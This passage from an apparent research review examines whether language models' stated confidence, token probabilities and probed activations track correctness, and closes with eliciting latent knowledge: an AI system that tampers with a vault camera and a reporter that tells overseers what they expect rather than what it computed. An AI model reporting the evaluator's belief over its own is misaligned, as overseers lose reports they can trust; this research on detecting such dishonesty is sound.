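| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severely dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the first three rows, the intervals for the two signals don't overlap, so the gap is probably real. But the gap disappeared in the darkest photographs, where the model made by far the most errors. Accuracy there fell to 22%, slightly below chance, while the average stated confidence was still 0.87 and the average token probability was only 0.057 lower than on the original photographs. The title's claim that the models know when they are wrong does not hold in this condition.

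The second model, SmolVLM, gave a readable confidence number in only one of five pilot attempts, so the study could not compare its reported confidence with its token probabilities. Those probabilities had areas between 0.54 and 0.96 across the conditions.

### What people infer from the text

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that token probabilities tend to distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence does. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in an experiment where models explained their answers without stating a numerical confidence. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then judged from the text how likely the answer was to be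 correct.

| Model and questions | AUROC2, token probabilities | AUROC2, readers' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

For the short answers, the internal signal was P(True). The readers mostly lacked specialized knowledge of the subjects, and the ordinary explanations did little to help them recognize errors. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct.

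The choice of questions may have widened the gap. The researchers picked questions so that the models' internal confidence would be spread fairly evenly from low to high. That spread makes it easier for the internal signal to separate right answers from wrong ones than in a random sample, where many confidence values may be close together.

The readers did become less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure," and "I am somewhat sure" had a smaller effect. The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, the readers' judgments were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

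## Testing whether the model uses the signal a probe finds

When a probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own ratings do, a researcher with labeled examples can decode more about correctness than the model reports. But the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, lists this as a separate problem from the misleading cues and overfitting discussed earlier.

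A network can also use information that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions changed the count, although probes could decode the count only weakly there. In the final layers, probes decoded the count accurately from those positions, but changing the activations had little effect, apparently because the network had already passed the information to the position that produces its output.

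### Steering and mediation

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see what the model does. Activation steering does this by adding a direction v to the activations x at some layer while the network runs:

x′ = x + αv

The direction is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, such as confident and unconfident answers. The constant α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. If the model's behavior changes as predicted, later layers must respond to that direction. Researchers can also remove part of the activations (ablation) or copy activations from one run into another (patching).

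A strong enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a network, so these experiments need controls. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B, which the researchers had instructed to give false answers about factual statements. They used a second network to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

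The first group had an advantage because the researchers had selected it partly for its influence on the output. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%). But much of what the probe relied on still had little influence on the answers.

A direction that works well for decoding may not work well for steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions in Llama-3.3-70B that separate true from false statements across many subjects. Steering along one of these general directions made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along subject-specific directions made it better.

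Steering shows that a change has an effect, and mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect passes through an intermediate quantity, the mediator. Suppose the steering strength is X, the mediator M is the model's confidence, and the outcome is whether the model abstains. The analysis fits two regressions:

M = aX + error

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + bM + constant

The effect of steering through confidence is a × b, and c′ is its effect through all other routes. This interpretation assumes that nothing besides steering influences both confidence and the outcome. The experiment doesn't guarantee this, because researchers control the steering strength but only observe confidence.

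### Four phases of answering and abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study, applied both methods to the decision to answer or abstain. In phase 1, GPT-4o and three other models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option and recalibrated it using a different set of questions. They separately asked each model to rate its answer on the ten-label scale described earlier. No prompt in this phase mentioned abstaining.

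Phase 2 gave the models the same questions, with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in phase 1.

The probability from phase 1 predicted when GPT-4o would abstain. An increase of 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Its standardized effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or any measured feature of the wording. However, the probability alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (a rough equivalent of R² for yes-or-no outcomes). The researchers estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the probability was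 about 77%, but the coefficients of their confidence-only regression imply 56%.

Phase 3 required access to activations, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They steered it on 500 other questions from the set. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

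In phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the phase 1 probability had effects of similar size (1.03 and 1.09 in standardized units). Adding the probability to a regression that already included the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

The last column of this table gives the threshold at which a model would abstain half the time when its phase 1 probability was 80%. A model that applied the instruction exactly to that probability would have a value of 80%.

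| Model | AUROC2, stated | AUROC2, output probability | Abstention in phase 2 | Threshold for abstaining half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 57% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 27% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 82% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 44% | 67% |

All four models were more cautious than the instruction required, and only DeepSeek came close to following it. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's figure therefore describes its behavior under a favorable prompt.

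### What the steering direction contained

The steering result is less direct evidence about confidence than it seems. The researchers found the direction by comparing 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured its best answer over abstaining with 25 on which it favoured that answer only weakly. The chosen answer had an average probability of 0.64 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, while the abstain option had 0.12 and 0.27. The direction therefore includes a tendency to choose or avoid the abstain option itself. Adding it could change how often Gemma abstains even if the network had no information about its chance of being right.

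The mediation analysis has the same problem. Steering had a total effect of −0.82 on the log-odds of abstaining. The study attributes −0.55 of this, or 67%, to a shift in confidence, and another 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But it measured the shift in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every answer. The mediator is therefore close to a continuous version of the outcome, and a large share of the effect would pass through it whatever the steering direction represented. A better mediator would compare the four answers only with each other.

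A later experiment by Kumaran avoids part of this problem. In Gemma 4 31B, he took the average difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, recorded before any prompt mentioned abstaining. He then removed the component along the corresponding direction for output probability. Steering towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Since the abstain option was not used to construct this direction, the result is better evidence that a state related to stated confidence can influence the decision.

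### Stated confidence predicts abstention better than its accuracy suggests

In all four models of the original study, stated confidence was worse than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still improved predictions of abstention in regressions that already included output probability, question difficulty and features of the wording. In phase 2, it raised the pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064. Output probability raised the pseudo-R² by 0.031 to 0.087 in regressions that already included stated confidence. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43, so each may capture a different influence on the decision to abstain.

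To look for a common source of stated confidence and output probability, the researchers trained linear probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. The activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in output probability. Once a regression included the activations, neither measure helped predict the other. The researchers conclude that both are partial readouts of a richer internal state. This is unsurprising for output probability, since the network computes it from the activations at that token.

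The researchers could learn much less from the activations about whether the answer was right. The linear probe for correctness had an area under the curve of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for output probability. Output probability is computed from the activations, so by the data-processing inequality the activations must contain at least as much information about correctness. The probe must therefore have missed some of it. The part of the probe's score that the two confidence measures did not explain predicted abstention at chance level (0.51). The study thus found no sign that Gemma acts on knowledge of its own correctness beyond what its confidence conveys.

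In contrast, a probe trained to predict abstention found a signal that the two confidence measures had missed. After the researchers removed the part of the probe's score that those measures explained, the remainder still predicted abstention with an area under the curve of 0.77. Controlling for difficulty and wording barely reduced this signal, and the researchers could not identify its source.

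Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where a model's reported confidence comes from. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence. Steering at the token just before the answer did not change the rating. Steering did change it at the line break just after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, and at the last token before the rating, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the network forms an assessment right after the answer and later retrieves it to produce the rating. The assessment at the line break can't be a response to the request for a rating, because the request comes later in the text.

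The line break might instead hold information about the answer's content. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence rating on a high-confidence question, and activations from a high-confidence question raised the rating on a low-confidence one. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, so the activations carried information about confidence itself.

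In Gemma 4, the activations after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran trained a probe for each, with areas under the curve of 0.94 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness. Combining the stated and probability-based measures gave about 0.82 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness, so the activations added a lot of information about the decision to abstain and almost none about correctness.

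### Steering the report towards an internal estimate

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about what activations contain. They had the base version of Qwen2.5-7B attempt each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict its success rate from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate.

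Miao and Ungar then looked for a direction that controls the model's ratings. They asked for ratings under eleven prompts, most of which included a note encouraging more or less confidence, and compared the activations for high and low ratings of the same question. Adding the direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised its average confidence on math problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. The effect on Qwen was much weaker on some question sets, such as questions about common misconceptions, where its average ranged only from 53% to 64%. Because the notes were instructions about how confident to be, the direction may partly represent obedience to them.

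In the final step, the researchers combined the probe and the steering. For each question, they used the probe to estimate the success rate, then chose the steering strength that would bring the average rating to that estimate. On math problems, this reduced the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures give factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

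The procedure shows that the probe's estimate is useful and that researchers can control the report. It doesn't test whether the model ordinarily uses the estimate, because the researchers themselves connected the estimate to the report. They could also have shown the user the probe's estimate directly, instead of running the model 50 more times per question to average its steered ratings.

### Rating and solving in one reply

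The researchers had the model produce ratings and solutions in separate runs because combining the tasks seemed to cause trouble. They compared the average difference in activations between high and low ratings with that between high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between these two directions reached +0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. In the combined setting, steering the ratings also made the solutions less accurate.

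Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the network treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of confidence. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Any contamination would therefore have to come from preparing to solve the problem. The negative cosine also doesn't establish that higher ratings went with lower accuracy. That would require correlating the ratings with the success rates under the combined prompt.

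### Why one probe finds so little and another so much

The area of 0.59 and the correlation of 0.80 come from studies that made different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. The DeepMind researchers tested whether activations predict correctness better than output probabilities do. Miao and Ungar compared their steered ratings with token probabilities only on measures such as calibration error, where a badly scaled signal can score poorly even if it ranks the answers well. Their correlation of 0.80 therefore doesn't show that the activations contain more information than the outputs.

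The labels also differed. Suppose a model's probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and a probe predicts that probability exactly. The probe's scores would have a correlation of 0.98 with success rates over 50 attempts, but only 0.58 with the results of single attempts, because many of those results depend on chance. The area under the curve for single attempts would be 0.83. The DeepMind study used one answer per question, which makes any probe look weaker.

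This can't be the whole explanation. Miao and Ungar plotted their probe's scores for individual answers, and the averages for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.91.

Lucky guesses on four-option questions don't explain the difference either. Gemma got 55.1% of the questions right. If it knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest, a probe that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would still have an area of about 0.86. Probes can also work on multiple-choice questions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained linear probes to pick the correct option, and the probes consistently did so more often than the models.

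The mix of questions is a more likely cause. Math problems range from easy to very hard, and their text shows much of the difference. The wording of an obscure factual question may offer few such clues. In Gemma 4, a probe at the end of the question predicted correctness with an area under the curve of only 0.53. If difficulty is the main signal, Miao and Ungar's probe may reflect the problems more than it reflects Qwen. Ashuach and colleagues cite work in which superficial patterns in the questions accounted for much of such probes' accuracy.

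The models also differed. One study used an instruction-tuned model with 27 billion parameters, and the other used a base model with 7 billion. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test one model on both kinds of question, with both kinds of label.

### Perpendicular weights can give correlated scores

In Qwen, the weights of Miao and Ungar's probes for accuracy and stated confidence had a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. They take this as evidence that the model represents the two signals separately. Kumaran found a similar result for correctness and abstention in Gemma 4, with a cosine of −0.01.

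The inference fails when activations vary together. Suppose a layer has only two activations, x₁ and x₂. The accuracy probe has weights (1, 0), so its score is x₁. The confidence probe has weights (0, 1), so its score is x₂. The weight vectors are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. On four questions, the activations are:

| Question | x₁ (accuracy score) | x₂ (confidence score) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 |
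| B | −1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

The scores have a correlation of 0.8. Both probes give low scores to A and B and high scores to C and D. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the probes agree perfectly even though their weights are still perpendicular. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses this construction to prove that two directions can have a cosine of 0 and a correlation of 1.

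For weights w₁ and w₂, the correlation between the scores is:

correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The formula equals the ordinary cosine for every pair of vectors only if the activations are uncorrelated and vary equally. Ying and colleagues used this weighted version to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another. It explained 98% of the variation in performance, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In some simulations, the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

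Regression can make the mismatch worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyzes the problem for regressions that don't penalize large weights. If the activations vary independently along different directions, the weight on each direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. For example, if one direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.005, their weights are 0.05 and 0.5. The second direction gets ten times the weight but barely affects the probe's score. Reversing the sign of its weight would produce a probe that has a cosine of −0.98 with the original, even though the two probes' scores would have a correlation of +0.98.

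Miao and Ungar penalized large weights, which reduces this distortion. But small cosines are also the norm in spaces with many dimensions. In the space of Qwen's roughly 3,600 activations per layer, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The result also depends on how researchers compute the directions. Directions computed from average differences in activations gave a cosine of up to +0.26 for the same two quantities.

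The same issue affects Kumaran's steering experiment. Removing the component along the output-probability direction made the remaining direction perpendicular to it, but activations along the two directions can still vary together. The direction he calls specific to stated confidence may therefore carry some information about output probability.

Miao and Ungar anticipated part of the objection in an appendix, where they extracted several directions for each signal and measured correlations on held-out data. Even the best-matching combinations of directions had a correlation of at most 0.40, and the directions for one signal explained little of the variation in the other. These checks take covariance into account, so the conclusion that the signals are only weakly related in Qwen still holds, even though the cosine alone doesn't support it.

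However, we would expect a weak relationship if Qwen's ratings are a poor guide to its accuracy. When two probes predict their targets well, their scores will be related about as strongly as the targets are. The geometry is then another description of the gap between knowledge and report, and doesn't explain its cause.

The appendix also reports that removing ten accuracy directions left 96% to 99% of the confidence probe's explained variance intact. But the researchers removed those directions from stored activations, not from the running network, so the removal could not have changed the ratings. A direct test would be to steer the model along the accuracy direction and record its ratings. If the ratings changed with the steering, but not with equally large pushes in random directions, then the internal estimate can influence the report, and the problem is how strongly the model uses it.

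## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not state

A probe can detect that "1814" is a wrong answer even if nothing in the network identifies 1905 as the right one. Similarly, people can realize that they have a date wrong without being able to recall the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore moves from the type-2 task to the type-1 task. It tests whether a model's activations favor the right answer over the alternatives more reliably than its outputs do.

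### Comparing pairs of answers

They start with a question and a set of plausible answers, some correct and some wrong. The correct ones can be different phrasings of the same answer. A score S, computed from the model in some way, gives each candidate a number. The model's knowledge according to that score, K, is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct candidate scores strictly higher:

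K = (pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the score ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the Norway question has two correct and three wrong candidates:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.80 |
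| June 1905 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 1814 | No | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 1907 | No | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1918 | No | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Two correct answers and three wrong ones make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. By generation probability, "1905" ranks above two wrong answers and "June 1905" ranks above one, so K is 3/6 = 0.5. By probe score, "1905" ranks above all three and "June 1905" ranks above two, so K is 5/6 = 0.83. K* is 0 in both cases because "June 1905" ranks below "1814".

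When there are no ties, K equals the area under the ROC curve for the candidate answers to one question. A tie counts as a loss in K but as half a win in the area. The larger difference is that researchers usually calculate the area over answers to many questions, so a signal that only reflects how difficult each question is can still produce a large area. Such a signal would give all five candidates for a question the same score, so K would be 0.

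Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically reliable margin. Internal scores can use the model's activations, but external scores can use only its token probabilities.

### A thousand attempts per question

The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these types because the answers are specific and hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, and added the true answer from a database for the 64% of questions where the samples did not include it. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) criticizes earlier probing studies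 for using artificial statements instead of a model's own output. Sampling avoids this problem and supplies wrong answers that the model is prone to give.

Another language model marked the answers. Its estimated accuracy against human labels was above 99%, but most answers were wrong and easy to mark. Between 91% and 100% of the answers it marked correct were correct, depending on the type of question. Marking errors matter most for K*, because a single error can flip it.

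The researchers compared a linear probe with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct. The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These differences are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

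For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the true answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. A stricter count, which required every sample to be wrong and the true answer to have a probability below 1%, gave 7.2%. These results are unlikely to be luck, because the study's counts for the marriage questions imply more than 200 distinct candidates per question on average, and a random score would rarely put the true answer first.

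The researchers also used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer (most probable token at each step) | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest generation probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
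| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

Using the probe to choose answers raised average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, a relative improvement of 12%. Gemma gained only one point despite having the largest gap in K. K covers every pair of correct and wrong answers, but the probe chooses correctly only if a correct answer scores above every wrong one. The comparison leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show whether the improvement required access to activations.

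### What the probe could have learned from its labels

The probe learned from labeled answers to 2,000 questions, while the external scores used no labels. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training data. A probe trained on questions about other books can't have learned from them who wrote a particular novel, so if it draws on that fact, the fact must come from the model. They also trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each question, mostly using questions the model could answer, to try to keep it from learning only which questions the model knows.

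However, the probe could have learned general cues that favor right answers. In its training data, the right answers were the model's usual answers that exactly matched the database, and the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2. The probe may have learned to score names higher when they are in the form the database uses, which would help it pick out a true answer added from the same database. A classifier given only the text of the question and the candidate answer would test this.

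The study's example shows why such a control matters. Gemma had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. K was 0.375 for generation probability, 0.625 for P(True) and 1 for the probe. But a rule that prefers candidates sharing a word with the question would also reach 1, because both correct candidates contain "Volvo" and none of the four wrong ones do. The probe also ranked one correct candidate only slightly above the highest-scoring wrong one, 0.080 to 0.065, while the other correct candidate scored 0.465.

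Using labels would not necessarily improve the external scores, because recalibrating a score changes neither K nor AUROC2. Labels could help with combining several scores or choosing the prompt that makes P(True) most informative.

### One internal score against every external score

Gekhman and colleagues reply that they only set out to show that hidden knowledge exists, for which one successful internal score is enough. One score is enough for the internal side of the definition, but the definition also requires that score to beat every possible external score. They tested three, after written confidence ratings did poorly in early trials. The results show that activations can rank these answers better than three common external scores, but a better prompt might still reduce or remove the gap.

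The strict rule about ties may also put P(True) at a disadvantage. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) lists saturation, where many scores are close to the maximum, as one reason a yes-or-no baseline can look weaker than it is. In the Volvo example, P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". If this tie counted as half a win, K would rise from 0.625 to 0.69.

### Recognizing an answer without producing it

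P(True) was the best external score in every comparison. For Llama, it was far ahead of the other two scores, which explains why Llama's gap was only 14%. A model may therefore fail to generate an answer but recognize it when someone proposes it. Knowledge that a user can elicit by asking the model to check an answer does not count as hidden under the definition.

The abilities to state a fact and to verify it also develop differently during training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while verification declined more slowly. When the researchers trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models stated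 the new answer but accepted both as correct. So a model's acceptance of the right answer is weak evidence of knowledge unless the model also rejects wrong answers, which K requires.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT 5.4. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, the model was right half the time. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. At those rates, if two people disagreed about a score and one was right, the model would judge both answers correctly about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88). However, random guessing would succeed half the time at judging a score but almost never at producing one. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

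### A verdict behind a misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises in the prompt. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.964.

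The model's outputs also contained most of this information. The difference between its output scores for "YES" and "NO" was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an area of 0.887, but the model scored "YES" above "NO" in every case. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by moving the scores to either side of the existing threshold. The probe's advantage in area fell from 0.076 in this model to 0.010 in a 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter one.

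This finding doesn't explain the 40% gap in the earlier study. A misplaced threshold can't lower K, which depends only on the order of the scores, and P(True) already uses the probabilities behind the model's verdict. Model size doesn't obviously explain the different results either, since Gemma-2-9B is about as large as the biggest model that Villuri and colleagues tested. The results may differ because their models checked conclusions against premises in the prompt, while the models in the earlier study had to recall obscure facts.

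A second experiment is more relevant to the doubts about the probe. When the models wrote conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Short names contain fewer such cues than written conclusions, but the Volvo example shows that they can contain some.

### Larger models and better prompts

Gekhman and colleagues had to generate and mark so many answers that they could only study models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Studies of larger models have mostly looked at behavior. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it without that text.

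GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. By reasoning before answering, models trained for reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not otherwise recall, but far fewer of the facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2025 study, suggest that a model may be able to state, in the right context, knowledge that seems to be available only in its activations.

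Part of the gap between encoded and known facts follows from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of the facts and know 72%. The results for reversed questions are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models.

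*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B on the four question types from the 2025 study. Reasoning increased the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 samples was correct. Even when the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single answers was 55.4%, compared with 45.7% without reasoning. The 2025 study prompted models to return only the answer, so a correct answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples might have appeared if the models had reasoned first.

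Training may also make stored facts easier to reach. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models don't retrieve stored facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning improves this. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that when models answer wrongly or say they are unsure, the correct answer is often among the high-probability candidates in their outputs.

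Ashuach and colleagues also used probes on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and found the same overall pattern as in the smaller models. But their probes take activations from the question alone, without any candidate answers, so they can't rank them. *Thinking to Recall* used no probe, so it doesn't show whether reasoning recovers the facts that a probe would rank first. Qwen3-32B has public weights, so researchers could test this by applying both reasoning and an answer-ranking probe to the same questions.

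## What the measurements contribute to eliciting latent knowledge

The studies of hidden knowledge could compare a probe's ranking with a database of facts, but people rely on a model's report most when they have no other way to find out what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center named this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Their paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), explains it with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond.

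The system considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the security camera would show after each. It then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the predicted video would look just as good. But to predict that video correctly, the system must somehow take the tampering into account. The owner would like to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that computation.

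### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious solution is to add a second output to the prediction network. This output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, uses the network's internal computation to answer questions in words. People train it on simple scenarios, where they are confident about what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

Training could produce two different kinds of reporter. The direct translator converts what the network has computed into human terms. For example, if the network represents what is at each point in space, the translator would find the diamond's position and describe it as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the planned actions. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the translator would answer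 that it is gone, while the simulator would answer that it is safe.

In the training scenarios, the labelers are always right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the labelers make mistakes, training favors the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues look for strategies that work even in the worst case. They see no guarantee that ordinary training would find the translator, though they don't claim that it will produce the simulator.

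The reporter in this story already has access to the network's internal computation, so reading activations does not by itself solve the problem.

### A theorem about training on feedback

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of the argument. They represent the training situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others, including the system's decisions and its reward. In their main example, an AI system receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't directly reward a correct answer about it. The system may still be able to infer sunshine from its effects on the other measurements.

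An answer is truthful if it matches the true value. It is honest if it is the value that the system itself considers most probable. If P_A stands for the system's own probabilities and o for what it observes, an answer y to a question about Y is honest when:

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

A report is truthful if it matches the truth, and honest if it matches what the system internally registers. For example, a football referee may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee calls a player offside because of one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. This definition of honesty does not account for confidence. A system that is 51% sure of sunshine and one that is 99% sure are both honest when they say "sunny", even if they then overstate how sure they are.

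If developers could check every answer, rewarding true answers would encourage honesty, because a system maximizes its expected reward by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough system with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. But in practice, an evaluator can only reward answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that maximizes the reward is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer even when its own best guess differs.

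According to the main theorem, training may produce a system that gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own, even if the evaluator would make mistakes only in situations outside training. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. These goals conflict only when the evaluator is wrong, which never happens in training, so a system that only tries to match the evaluator gets the full reward there.

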